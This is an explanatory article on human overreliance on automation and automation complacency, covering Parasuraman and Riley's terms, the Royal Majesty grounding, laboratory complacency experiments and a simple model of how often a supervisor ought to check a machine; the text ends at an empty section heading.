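# Overreliance on automation and the disengagement of the people who supervise it

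## Supervising a machine and relying on it too much

Automation is the use of a machine, usually a computer, to do something a person used to do. It seldom removes the person altogether, but it changes their job to supervision. A ship's officer whose autopilot steers, a test driver in a self-driving car and a programmer who reviews an AI agent's proposed changes all watch, approve and occasionally take over. Overreliance on automation means relying on a machine more than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Accident researchers and control room designers have worried about it for decades, and they often mention it together with boredom, wandering attention and missed warnings.

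### From operator to supervisor

*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes the supervisor's share of the work as setting objectives, making strategic decisions at critical points, monitoring the system's behavior and overriding it when it goes wrong. The machine does the continuous steering and adjusting. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, reports the view of Warm and colleagues that automation moves the operator from active control to monitoring, however good the display is. As a result, the person's main remaining task is watching for rare failures, which people do badly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge counted this among the "ironies of automation".

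Some people who supervise machines, such as watch officers and pilots in cruise, oversee a continuous process and may wait hours for anything to happen. Others, such as radiologists and programmers working with AI, have to accept or reject each piece of output.

Many engineers now prefer the term "human-machine teaming". *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) defines human-machine interaction as communication through an interface, with the person able to act as decision-maker. It defines teaming as a partnership that pursues a shared objective. In human-autonomy teaming, the person and an autonomous agent have distinct roles and depend on each other's work.

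A machine designed as a teammate must not only work but also keep its partner informed and hand over control in a way the partner can follow. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) includes both requirements and notes that handovers matter more as autonomy grows, because the operator is further from active control when one comes. Some projects would also have the machine monitor the person. MIT News describes work at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory on AI "teammates" that could sense a partner's mental fatigue and suggest a remedy. Most of the control and coordination functions in the taxonomy are still human-led, so a person has to notice when the machine is wrong.

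### Reliance, trust and overreliance

A person relies on a machine when they act, or refrain from acting, on the assumption that it has done its part correctly. A pilot relies on the autopilot when they leave the controls alone while it holds altitude, and a doctor relies on an AI when they sign a report it drafted. An observer can see reliance, whereas trust is an attitude, the expectation that the machine will perform as needed when the outcome is uncertain. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue that the two should be kept separate because a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

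Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, likewise treat overreliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling or attitude. Their example is a programmer who accepts AI-written code containing a security hole despite having the expertise to act differently. They write that trust guides the intention to rely, but that other things also influence the act, such as the wish to save time or reduce workload. They also call overreliance the consequence of excessive trust, which is hard to reconcile with these other influences, since a programmer who approves unread code to save time may not trust the tool much.

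People can also become dependent on a machine, meaning that they are unable, or less able than before, to do the task without it. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, a failure of judgement in a particular instance, from "overdependence", a lasting pattern of substituting the machine for one's own judgement and learning, and either can occur without the other.

Experiments on AI advice usually judge reliance case by case. Accepting wrong advice counts as over-reliance, rejecting correct advice counts as under-reliance, and appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from wrong and acting accordingly. This rule suits a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the right answers, but even there researchers have not settled on a measure. Raees and Papangelis screened 729 search results, kept 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and found the field's constructs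 still fragmented.

The case-by-case rule fits a working supervisor less well. Suppose a machine is right 999 times in 1,000 and its supervisor checks one output in ten. Sooner or later an unchecked error will get through, which counts as over-reliance under the rule. But whether the supervisor relied too much depends on how much harm the error does and how much work the extra checking would have taken. The rule can also overrate supervisors. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will score well, yet Raees and Papangelis point out that this person is merely complying. A definition based on reliability and stakes avoids both problems, but it requires a judgement about how much checking a job deserves.

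### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard vocabulary dates from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley described four ways people deal with automation. Use means voluntarily turning the automation on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, which can lead operators to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting or underusing it. Abuse means that designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation.

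False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley. When faults are rare, even an accurate alarm can be false most of the times it sounds. Suppose a fault is present in one check out of 10,000, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also goes off in 1% of the checks where there is no fault. In a million checks, it will catch 99 of the 100 faults and sound falsely 9,999 times. An operator who assumes each alarm is false will be right about 99% of the time, and may soon stop responding or turn the alarm off. Designers make this more likely when they choose the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is.

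Efforts to reduce misuse can therefore encourage disuse. More warnings may make people check more, or teach them to ignore warnings. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which still uses the four terms, concludes that a test of how well people work with AI has to measure both whether they catch its errors and whether they leave its correct output alone. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, since a badly conceived system can push its operators into either.

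### Automation bias and automation complacency

Automation bias is using a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) emphasizes discounting contradictory information in its definition, which covers two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In a commission error, a person acts on the machine's wrong advice. Ibrahim and colleagues note that writers on AI often describe overreliance in terms of commission errors. That makes sense for a chatbot, which nearly always offers an answer, but omission errors are the greater danger for someone supervising a machine that rarely gives alerts.

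Automation complacency, which laboratory experiments established in the early 1990s, means monitoring an automated system less than a stated standard requires, and so missing its failures or catching them late. A plant operator is complacent if they should read a gauge every ten minutes but read it hourly because the pump has never failed, and so miss a failure. A doctor shows automation bias if they see a shadow on a scan but report the scan as clear because they trust the software, which marked it clear, over what they saw.

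### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

Nearly all of these ideas apply to the grounding of the passenger ship Royal Majesty. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the accident in detail. Its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), includes the officers' testimony and the ship's records.

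The cruise ship left St. George's, Bermuda, for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995, with 1,509 people aboard. Its autopilot steered along a programmed track using positions from a GPS satellite receiver. A second receiver, Loran-C, calculated the position independently, using signals from radio stations on land. The navigator tested the equipment before departure and found it "perfect". Half an hour into the voyage, the two receivers' positions were within about a mile of each other.

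About 52 minutes into the voyage, the cable to the GPS antenna separated at its connector. Investigators found no other damage to the cable and never established why it separated, though it lay exposed on the roof of the bridge, where a crew member could trip over it, and someone had painted over it at least twice. Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the position from the ship's speed and heading without correcting for wind or current. The only signs were a series of chirps lasting one second in all and the small letters SOL and DR on the receiver's screen, which was in the chart room behind the main console. The receiver could have set off a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

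The receiver flagged the new positions as invalid, but the autopilot accepted them because its maker had not programmed it to read the flag. The one remaining automatic check was an alarm that sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate. The receiver was now also using dead reckoning, with the same speed and compass inputs, so the two positions matched however far the ship drifted.

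The ship drifted off its track for more than 33 hours, pushed by an east-northeasterly wind, and ended 17 miles to the west. The officers plotted its position on the chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the plots could only match the GPS display. The chief officer testified that he had also compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on 10 June and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because the ship was already far off course and the Loran-C receiver showed the true position after the grounding. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

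At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably another buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. Glare on the water kept him from confirming it by eye, but he told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy. The second officer took over at 20:00. He never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights that turned out to be on Nantucket Island, then blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action.

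A depth alarm might have warned him as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The officers said they normally set it to 3 metres at sea, but it was still at zero, the setting they used in port to stop it sounding continuously. At 22:25 the ship ran onto Rose and Crown Shoal, about ten miles east of Nantucket. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The weather was clear, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue.

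The NTSB listed the watch officers' overreliance on the automated bridge first in its statement of probable cause, which also cited inadequate training, deficient design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues he had. This is misuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, although the officers had good reason to trust the GPS, which had worked reliably on the ship for three and a half years. That record could justify confidence in the receiver, but not giving up the old practice of using two independent sources of position, especially near some of the most dangerous shoals on the American coast.

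For most of the voyage the crew made errors of omission, failing to act when no alarm sounded. The chief officer made an error of commission when he relied on a wrong position and reported the wrong buoy. Automation bias is clearest in the last two hours, when the second officer trusted the map on the screen even though a buoy was missing and his own lookouts' reports contradicted it.

Establishing that the officers were complacent takes more care, because it requires a standard to judge them against. The company's written orders required officers to check the position at least every 30 minutes, but did not specify a method or require them to compare the receivers. The master wanted hourly plots, and the officers made them. The NTSB judged the officers by customary seamanship and by their duty to watch the receiver's status, and found them deficient on both counts.

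The depth alarm left at zero is a small instance of disuse that began as a way to silence a nuisance. Abuse describes the owner and the suppliers better than the crew. The owner and suppliers left the officers without formal training on the system, with a crucial display out of sight and an alarm that no one had wired up. The equipment also changed its source of position with almost no indication to the crew. *On Your Watch*, a later study of the grounding, examines this problem and how to make automated systems better team players.

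### From inattention to overreliance

The investigators could show overreliance from what the officers did, but they had no comparable evidence that the officers were bored or inattentive. The NTSB cited a warning in the autopilot's manual that a navigator overseeing a faultless system might lose interest in it. But these officers plotted fixes, answered the master's calls and acknowledged their lookouts, and nobody measured their attention.

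Much writing on automation moves readily between poor supervision of a machine and overreliance on it. UXmatters' *Designing for Doubt* (2026) defines complacency as a decline in vigilance and engagement as trust in the system grows, so its definition ties inattention to trust. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) classes complacency as a form of overtrust, and *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023) treats poor vigilance as part of people's propensity to over-rely on automation. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021) notes that authors often cite complacency alongside boredom, and that boredom rises when an operator defers to the machine in repetitive, undemanding work.

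These accounts differ about what causes what, and few of them separate a person's attention from their trust or conduct. They share the inference that boredom, inattention and failing vigilance show that a person relies too much on the machine. A manager or an accident investigator might draw the same inference from seeing an operator yawn.

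## Automation complacency and the experiments that established it

### From incident reports to a definition

Complacency became a technical term in aviation as a label for incident reports. On 15 April 1976 NASA opened its Aviation Safety Reporting System, which let pilots and air traffic controllers report hazards and their own mistakes in confidence. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, counted 1,464 reports in the first three months, most of them from aircrew. Complacency was one of the terms used to code the reports. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, quotes its definition as self-satisfaction that may lead to non-vigilance, "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state".

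One of those first reports shows how hard the word "unjustified" is to apply. On 16 May the computer that processed radar data at the Miami control centre failed for five minutes. The frozen-display warning also failed, so the screens still looked normal. Any controller who trusted the screen during those minutes made a false assumption about the system, but had little reason to suspect a fault.

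The definition also describes a state of mind, which an analyst cannot see in a written report. Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, likewise defined complacency in 1981 as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion", but he asked in the paper's title whether the term was useful for air safety. Some specialists still doubt that it is. According to *Complacency*, an entry in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, critics object that nobody has defined the term precisely and that using it creates an illusion of understanding. The reasoning is circular if an investigator infers complacency from a missed warning and then gives complacency as the reason the crew missed it.

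*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and gives a working definition of complacency, in which a person monitors an automated system less often than some standard or optimal rate and performs observably worse as a result.

This definition replaces self-satisfaction and suspicion with things an experimenter can count, such as missed failures or glances at a display. Its weakness is that it depends on a standard, which most experimenters have not tried to set. Instead, they have compared how many failures people catch under two arrangements and taken the better figure as a sign of what was possible.

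### The 1993 experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, produced the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Their participants used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer, with three tasks on the screen at once. They did two of them by hand, steering a drifting marker back onto a target (tracking) and managing the fuel supply. The third was to watch the engine gauges for malfunctions. An automated monitor did most of this monitoring, and participants had to catch any malfunctions it missed.

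*Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2008), a review co-written by one of the original experimenters, reports that the three-task experiment had 24 participants, none of them pilots. Each person worked for two hours, in four 30-minute sessions. For some, the monitor's reliability never changed. Half of this group had a monitor that caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions, or 88%, and the other half had one that caught 9 of 16, or 56%. (Parasuraman and Manzey give the lower figure as 52%.) For the rest, reliability alternated between the high and low levels every ten minutes.

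People in the constant-reliability group detected 33% of the malfunctions that the monitor missed, compared with 82% in the variable-reliability group. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes, by which time participants had some experience of how their monitor behaved.

Averaged over the experiment, the automated monitors in both groups caught roughly 72% of malfunctions, so this result is not evidence that a better machine makes people complacent. Half of the constant-reliability group had a monitor that missed seven in every 16. The groups differed in whether the monitor's performance stayed constant. Someone whose monitor keeps getting better and worse has a reason to go on checking it.

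Out of 100 malfunctions, an automated monitor of that average reliability would miss about 28. At the rates the experimenters found, a person used to constant reliability would catch nine of those, so person and machine together would miss 19. A person used to variable reliability would catch 23, reducing the combined misses to five.

In a second experiment, the researchers removed the tracking and fuel management tasks. Sixteen new participants only had to watch the gauges, with help from the same kind of imperfect automated monitor. They caught nearly every failure, whether the monitor's reliability was constant or variable.

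### Why the result points to a shift of attention

The second experiment matters as much as the first because it helps rule out several ordinary explanations for the misses. People who had only the gauges to watch saw the malfunctions, so they were not too hard to see. Boredom is also an unlikely cause, since these people did far better even though watching gauges that a machine usually handles is duller than doing so while flying.

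The variable-reliability group had the same three tasks and still caught 82% of the failures, so the workload was not too heavy for a person to watch the gauges reasonably well.

The remaining explanation is how people divided their attention. A marker drifts off target as soon as someone stops steering it, whereas gauges with an automated monitor rarely need anyone to step in. After 20 minutes with a monitor that behaved consistently, people seem to have shifted some of their attention from the gauges to the manual tasks. This kind of complacency is active in the sense that attention moves to other work, though not necessarily by conscious decision. It differs from the loss of attention that comes from having too little to do.

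Parasuraman and Manzey likewise concluded from the wider literature that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. Singh and colleagues note that the 1993 experimenters had already distinguished complacency from boredom and low workload. Other researchers used the word differently. Also in 1993, Braby, Harris and Muir reported that low workload could lead to complacency, which is nearly the opposite claim. This difference in usage causes some of the confusion over whether complacent operators are busy or idle.

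The attention account rests on an inference, because the 1993 result is a count of missed failures, which cannot show where attention went. The comparison between one task and three is also between two experiments with different participants, and the samples were small.

In a 2001 experiment described by Gawron, Prinzel and colleagues at NASA gave 40 students a similar combination of tasks: monitoring an automated system, managing fuel and tracking. The students also filled in the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, a 20-item questionnaire that Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman had developed to measure attitudes towards everyday automation such as cash machines and cruise control. Singh and colleagues thought that a complacent attitude would affect behaviour only when combined with other conditions, such as high workload, fatigue and inexperience with the equipment.

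Students who scored above the median on the scale did worse at monitoring, as the scale would predict, but they also did worse at tracking. If they had neglected the automated system to concentrate on tracking, they should have tracked at least as well as the others. Perhaps they were less skilled, or less interested in the exercise. A shift of attention explains the difference between constant and variable reliability well, but it explains less convincingly why some individuals miss more than others.

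### The study that found no complacency

Thackray and Touchstone (1989), two researchers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), looked for complacency and mostly failed to find it. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, they seated 40 students at a mock radar console for two hours. Sixteen aircraft, each labeled with its altitude and speed, moved along two flight paths. The students had to spot any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, as well as a simpler fault in which three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude.

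Half of the students had a computer aid that announced pairs of aircraft at the same altitude. The experimenters warned them that the aid would miss a few pairs and told them that backing it up was an important part of the job. The aid missed two of the 24 pairs in a session, one in the first half hour and one near the end. It was therefore about 92% reliable, slightly higher than the more reliable monitor in the 1993 experiment.

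Thackray and Touchstone had predicted that students with the aid would come to depend on it and would miss more of its failures than unaided students would, and that the difference would grow over the session. Neither prediction held. Between them, the 20 aided students detected 35 of the 40 conflicts that the aid missed, and the 20 unaided students detected 36 of the same 40. Every miss in either group came in the last half hour. Boredom and tiredness rose steeply over the two hours, by about the same amount in both groups.

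The 1993 experiments suggest that the null result may have occurred because the students had no other work competing with the monitoring. They also had to look for Xs, but these appeared in the altitude readings, which they were already checking for two aircraft at the same height. In the 1993 simulation, by contrast, the tracking and fuel tasks took time away from watching the gauges.

Thackray and Touchstone offered a different explanation. They said that their student volunteers usually took such tasks seriously, and that these students knew the point of the job was to back up the aid. Consistent with this, the aided and unaided students later rated their own effort and attentiveness similarly. The study does not show which explanation is right, because no student had a competing task and every aided student heard the warning. It does show that a reliable aid, two hours of watching and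 considerable boredom are not enough to make people miss more of the aid's failures.

The null result had one exception. Aided students took 28.2 seconds on average to notice the first conflict that the aid missed, compared with 14.1 seconds for unaided students. Some of the aided students were very slow. This delay looks like complacency, if the term includes catching a failure late.

By the end of the session the gap had nearly closed, to 26.0 seconds for the aided students and 23.9 for the unaided, mainly because the unaided students had slowed down. The aided students' time barely changed.

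### Moving the gauges

In the 1993 simulation, the engine gauges were at one side of the screen, away from the tracking task. People may have missed malfunctions there because they were looking at the tracking display. If so, the problem was the layout, and a designer could fix it by moving the gauges.

In the mid-1990s, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested whether poor monitoring came from the way people scanned the screen. They put the gauges in the centre of the display, but people still caught fewer failures when the automated monitor's reliability was constant than when it varied. Singh and colleagues concluded that the cause was a failure of attention rather than scanning.

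Duley and colleagues went further in 1997 and superimposed the gauges on the tracking display, so that anyone looking at the tracking was also looking at the gauges. The complacency effect remained, so evidently a person can look straight at an instrument without taking in what it shows. This experiment is more telling than the one with the gauges in the middle of the screen, where people could ignore them by looking elsewhere.

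Designers may therefore need to do more than move a display to a better position. The officers of the Royal Majesty had a crucial display out of sight in the chart room, which was certainly bad design, but these experiments give little reason to think that moving it to the main console would have fully solved the problem. A better position might still help when the person would otherwise never look at the instrument. Neither experiment tested that, because the gauges in the original layout were already on the same screen.

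### Pilots and controllers

Most of the participants so far were students or other people without flying experience, using an unfamiliar program. Professional pilots might do better because they have learned to scan instruments habitually.

Singh, Parasuraman and colleagues tested pilots on the simulation in studies published in 1993 and 1998, and found much the same complacency as in other participants. In 2001 Galster and Parasuraman tested general aviation pilots qualified to fly on instruments, using an automated system like those in real cockpits that monitors the engines and alerts the crew. The pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions with the system than when they monitored the engines themselves.

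Galster and Parasuraman's comparison is more useful than the one between constant and variable reliability, because airlines and regulators do have to choose between having a system and not having it. The 82% figure from 1993 has no direct counterpart in practice, since no manufacturer would sell an engine monitor whose reliability dropped every ten minutes to keep the pilot alert.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, also compared how experienced air traffic controllers performed with and without automation, in this case an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. They simulated Free Flight, a scheme in which pilots and controllers would share decisions about routes and separation. When the aid worked properly, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was imperfect, and the controllers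 detected a particular conflict better without the aid than with it when it failed.

Metzger and Parasuraman also recorded eye movements. Controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less than those who detected it. This is direct evidence linking a missed failure to reduced monitoring in the same person, which a count of misses cannot provide. It fits the second part of Parasuraman and Manzey's definition, but it does not show how much looking would have been enough.

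The eye movements suggest that people miss failures because they do not look, and the superimposed gauges suggest that they miss them even when they do. Both can be true, because someone who has stopped expecting trouble from an instrument may look at it less often and also take in less when they do look. An eye tracker detects only the first change, so it will tend to underestimate the drop in attention.

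The controllers' result also differs from Thackray and Touchstone's, though both studies used simulated air traffic. The professionals did worse with an aid, while the students did not. Experience could explain this only if it somehow made things worse. The range of other work a controller has to do is a more likely reason, but the two studies differ in so many ways that this remains a guess.

### Practice

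The pilots were expert flyers, but they were as new to the simulation and its automated system as the students were. Some of the misses might have come from people who were still learning the tasks and had too little attention to spare for the gauges until the tracking became routine.

Singh, Sharma and Parasuraman gave people either 30 or 60 minutes of manual practice on all three tasks before the automated sessions. The extra half hour did not reduce complacency. As before, people missed more failures when the monitor's reliability was constant than when it varied.

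In 2005 Singh and other co-workers ran three more experiments, which the 2008 review summarises. In the first, people with longer training detected slightly more failures, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and detection fell within each session and from one session to the next. In the second, more training with the automation itself had no effect on detection. In the third, telling people that they were succeeding or failing at the task did not improve detection either.

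Parasuraman and Manzey conclude from such results that simple practice does not overcome complacency. This is fair if the conclusion is limited to simple practice. An hour is long enough for someone to learn to keep a marker on a target, but it is short compared with the months or years an operator works with one system. Such practice also does little to show people how the automation fails, which training with deliberate failures would do.

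If the attention account is right, ordinary practice should not help. Operators who get better at tracking have some attention to spare, but nothing in the practice directs it to the gauges, and another hour in which the automated monitor behaves predictably may reinforce their belief that they can put off checking them.

The studies of the effect are less independent than their number suggests. Parasuraman, Singh or both took part in nearly all the work on constant reliability, display position, expertise and practice, and much of it used versions of the same simulation. Repeated results from one group show that the effect is stable in that setting, but they are weaker evidence for settings where the gauges, the competing work or the consequences of a mistake are quite different. The eye-movement data and the tests on working controllers are therefore particularly important, since they depart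 furthest from the original setup.

### Rare failures and the first failure

A common objection is that the machines in these experiments fail unrealistically often. Even the more reliable automated monitor in the 1993 study missed one malfunction in eight, and a cockpit system that unreliable would never enter service. By contrast, the satellite receiver on the Royal Majesty had worked reliably for years before it lost its signal.

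The objection is right that the machines in these experiments fail far more often than real ones, but this does not mean the experiments exaggerate complacency. A person who sees the monitor miss something every few minutes is constantly reminded to check it. If people neglect a machine that fails this often, they will probably neglect one that almost never fails at least as much. Other features of a laboratory do push people towards more complacency than they would show at work, because a pilot may die after missing a real engine fault, while a student loses nothing by missing a simulated one.

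Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) addressed the failure rate by using the same kind of multitask simulation but letting the automation fail only once in a session, either early or late. Only about half of the participants noticed the failure, and fewer noticed it when it came late. So complacency does not depend on frequent failures. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) also tested whether people could detect a single automation failure over three sessions while they flew a simulated aircraft by hand and monitored several displays.

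A single failure is also a first failure, and researchers have found that people often handle a machine's first failure worse than later ones, which they call the first-failure effect. For example, Thackray and Touchstone's students took a long time to notice the first conflict that the aid missed. They had been told that the aid would sometimes miss things, but until then they had only seen it work, and the warning apparently didn't prepare them as well as seeing a failure would have.

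People do not always change their behaviour after a failure, however. Gawron describes experiments by Victor Riley in which students could let an automated aid sort characters into letters and numbers while they corrected the position of a drifting marker. Between 35% and 50% of them used the aid, depending on the workload, and the share did not fall after the aid failed. When Riley repeated the experiment with pilots, a third of them kept using the aid the whole time it was failing. The participants were choosing whether to use a machine, not how closely to watch one, so the results do not contradict the first-failure effect. But they suggest that one visible failure may not make everyone more careful.

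The first automation failure is often the one that matters for preventing accidents, because a ship or aircraft may not survive it. Averaging over many failures in an experiment therefore tends to overstate how well people would handle the first one.

Single-failure experiments yield only one yes-or-no result per participant, even if each person spends an hour in the laboratory. If 10 of 20 participants notice the failure, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. An experimenter therefore needs many participants to show that one display or procedure is better than another, which is partly why researchers kept using machines that fail often.

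One failure in half an hour is still far more frequent than one in three years. People in a laboratory also know they are in an experiment. Unlike a watch officer on a quiet night, they have good reason to suspect that something will happen before they go home. Thackray and Touchstone thought that definitive answers might require long field studies in which experimenters occasionally introduced failures into real or highly realistic work. Such studies would be expensive, and hard to justify aboard an aircraft with passengers.

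It is also hard to judge an operator by a single missed failure. Suppose a fault stays visible for one minute and an operator looks at the gauge every two minutes without fail. They will catch half of all such faults, about the rate Molloy and Parasuraman found. Whether they check often enough depends on how often faults occur, how much harm the faults do and what else the operator has to attend to.

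## How much checking is enough

In 2000, Moray and Inagaki criticised the research on complacency, arguing that a missed failure does not prove complacency because a person with several displays to watch cannot look at all of them at once. Even an ideal observer, who looks at each display as often as they should, will sometimes miss a brief signal while looking at another. An operator is complacent only if they look less often than the ideal observer would. Moray later used "sceptical" for looking too often, at the expense of other work, and "eutectic" for looking the right amount.

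The objection applies to most of the experiments on complacency, including the one from 1993, because they set no such standard. The participants may well have been complacent, but a count of misses cannot show whether they were.

### A simple standard

A short calculation illustrates how someone could set the right checking rate for an operator who supervises a packing machine. A fault can develop at any moment, and it spoils goods until the operator notices. Each check costs c, faults occur at an average rate of r per hour, and an unnoticed fault costs h per hour.

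If the operator checks every T hours, the checks cost c/T per hour. A fault is as likely to start just after a check as just before the next one, so on average it lasts for half the interval, or T/2. As long as faults are fairly rare, the total is

cost per hour ≈ c/T + r·h·T/2

Checking more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

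best T = √(2c / (r·h))

Suppose a check takes 5 seconds of working time, a fault occurs once in ten hours on average (r = 0.1), and each hour of unnoticed fault wastes four hours of work, or 14,400 seconds. The best interval between checks is then 5 minutes. If a new machine is ten times more reliable (r = 0.01), the best interval is about 16 minutes. The table compares that choice with two others the operator might make.

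| Faults per hour | Time between checks | Checking, seconds per hour | Losses from faults, seconds per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 minutes | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 0.01 | 5 minutes | 60 | 6 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 16 minutes | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| 0.01 | 50 minutes | 6 | 60 | 66 |

People should therefore check a more reliable machine less often, but their checking should fall more slowly than the failure rate. If the machine has a tenth as many faults, the operator should check it about a third as often. An operator who instead checks a tenth as often, going from every 5 minutes to every 50, will do exactly as badly as one who keeps checking every 5 minutes.

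The ideal operator also notices faults later when the machine is more reliable, after about 8 minutes on average instead of two and a half, so a slow response to a reliable machine's failure is not in itself a sign of complacency. Small departures from the best interval also add little to the total cost. Checking the first machine every 10 minutes instead of every 5 raises it by only a quarter.

Stakes affect the formula just as the failure rate does, so programmers who check an AI's code less when little depends on it may be acting sensibly. High stakes can also justify checking a machine that almost never fails. The GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty had worked for three and a half years, or about 30,000 hours, before its antenna cable separated, and the grounding cost about $7 million. If every such failure led to a grounding, leaving the receiver unchecked would cost about $230 an hour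 on average. If only one in ten did, it would still cost $23 an hour, far more than a minute of an officer's time. A rate estimated from one failure is unreliable, but comparing the ship's two receivers every hour would have been worthwhile even if the estimate were several times too high.

### What the calculation leaves out

People can look straight at an instrument and miss what it shows, but the formula assumes that a check always reveals a fault. If each look has a 50% chance of revealing the fault, faults last three times as long on average at the same checking interval, and the best interval in the first example falls from 5 minutes to about 3. This calculation still assumes that a second look is as likely to reveal the fault as the first, but a person who overlooked a fault because they expected none may well overlook it again.

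The operator also has to know the failure rate, and a good record is weaker evidence of it than it seems. A machine that fails once in ten hours on average still has about a 5% chance of running for 30 hours without a fault, so an operator who has watched 30 fault-free hours cannot confidently rule out that rate. The operator would need about 300 fault-free hours to have the same level of confidence that faults occur no more than once in 100 hours. Even then, a software update or a change in the weather may make the old record irrelevant.

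Faults can also be correlated with each other or with the check itself. A check is useful only if an error in the machine can change the check's result. The officers of the Royal Majesty plotted positions from the same receiver they were meant to be checking, so plotting every five minutes instead of every hour would not have helped.

Finally, a passenger or patient may bear most of the harm from a fault, while the operator does all the checking. If the operator in the first example bore only a hundredth of the harm, the best interval for them would be 50 minutes instead of 5, which is far too long for everyone else.

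Mackowiak and Wiederholt (2011) study a similar problem in economics in *Inattention to Rare Events*, which models people who plan for different contingencies but can process only limited information. The model predicts that people will be unprepared for an event if it is improbable, if the best response is unrelated to what they normally do, and if each person gains more from an action when others take it too. The first two conditions often hold for someone supervising automation, who may have to take manual control after months without using the controls. The paper also compares how much attention people choose to give with the amount that would be efficient for everyone, which matters whenever a supervisor's mistakes affect others.

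### Testing people against a standard

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) took up Moray and Inagaki's challenge in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They had already repeated the 1993 experiment with 24 participants and an eye tracker. People whose automated monitor had a constant reliability of 87.5% caught the smallest share of its failures and looked at the gauges least. To find out whether they looked too little, Bagheri and Jamieson had other people look at one display at fixed intervals, paced by a metronome, and measured how much performance suffered as the intervals grew. They then calculated which division of glances would give the best combined result on all three tasks.

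By Bagheri and Jamieson's method, the operator should look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, the tracking display every 1.5 seconds and the fuel display every 8.5 seconds. These intervals were almost the same whether the automated monitor caught 87.5% of malfunctions or 56%, which seems to contradict the square-root formula. The results differ because the two methods weigh missed malfunctions differently. The more reliable monitor missed two malfunctions every ten minutes and the less reliable one missed seven, but Bagheri and Jamieson treated an operator's missing both of the two as no less serious than missing all seven. This suited an experiment in which the three tasks counted equally. In a factory, seven missed faults usually do more damage than two, and the square-root formula would make the checking interval nearly twice as long for the better monitor. The same rate of checking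 could therefore be judged complacent by one method and reasonable by the other.

People with the constantly reliable monitor at first looked at the gauges too little by Bagheri and Jamieson's own standard. Their monitoring got worse over the first half hour, then improved, and by the eighth of the twelve ten-minute blocks it was about as efficient as the other groups'. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency had not caused the poor monitoring, because complacency should grow as people gain experience with a reliable machine.

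That conclusion goes a little too far, because Moray and Inagaki's definition requires only a shortfall in checking, and there was one early on, whatever its cause. The recovery does suggest that people were learning how to divide their time rather than growing steadily more careless. Their detection rate stayed low even after their checking recovered, so an experimenter who counted only misses would have overlooked the change.

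In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) also found that people adjust their checking sensibly. His meta-analysis of earlier experiments showed that people check an aid's advice against other information less often as the advice becomes more dependable. In his own experiment, 125 people kept a marker on target while an imperfect aid helped them look for threats in images, which they could also check themselves. Their behaviour moved towards an optimum that Schuler had calculated, though he cautions that the optimum needs further testing. In related experiments, participants gave up some accuracy in finding threats to give more attention to tracking.

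Schuler's participants learned after each trial whether they had been right. Supervisors at work seldom get such prompt feedback, and may never hear about a fault that did no harm. People who can find a good rate of checking in the laboratory may therefore fail to find it on the job, even if their attitude is the same.

### The 70% threshold

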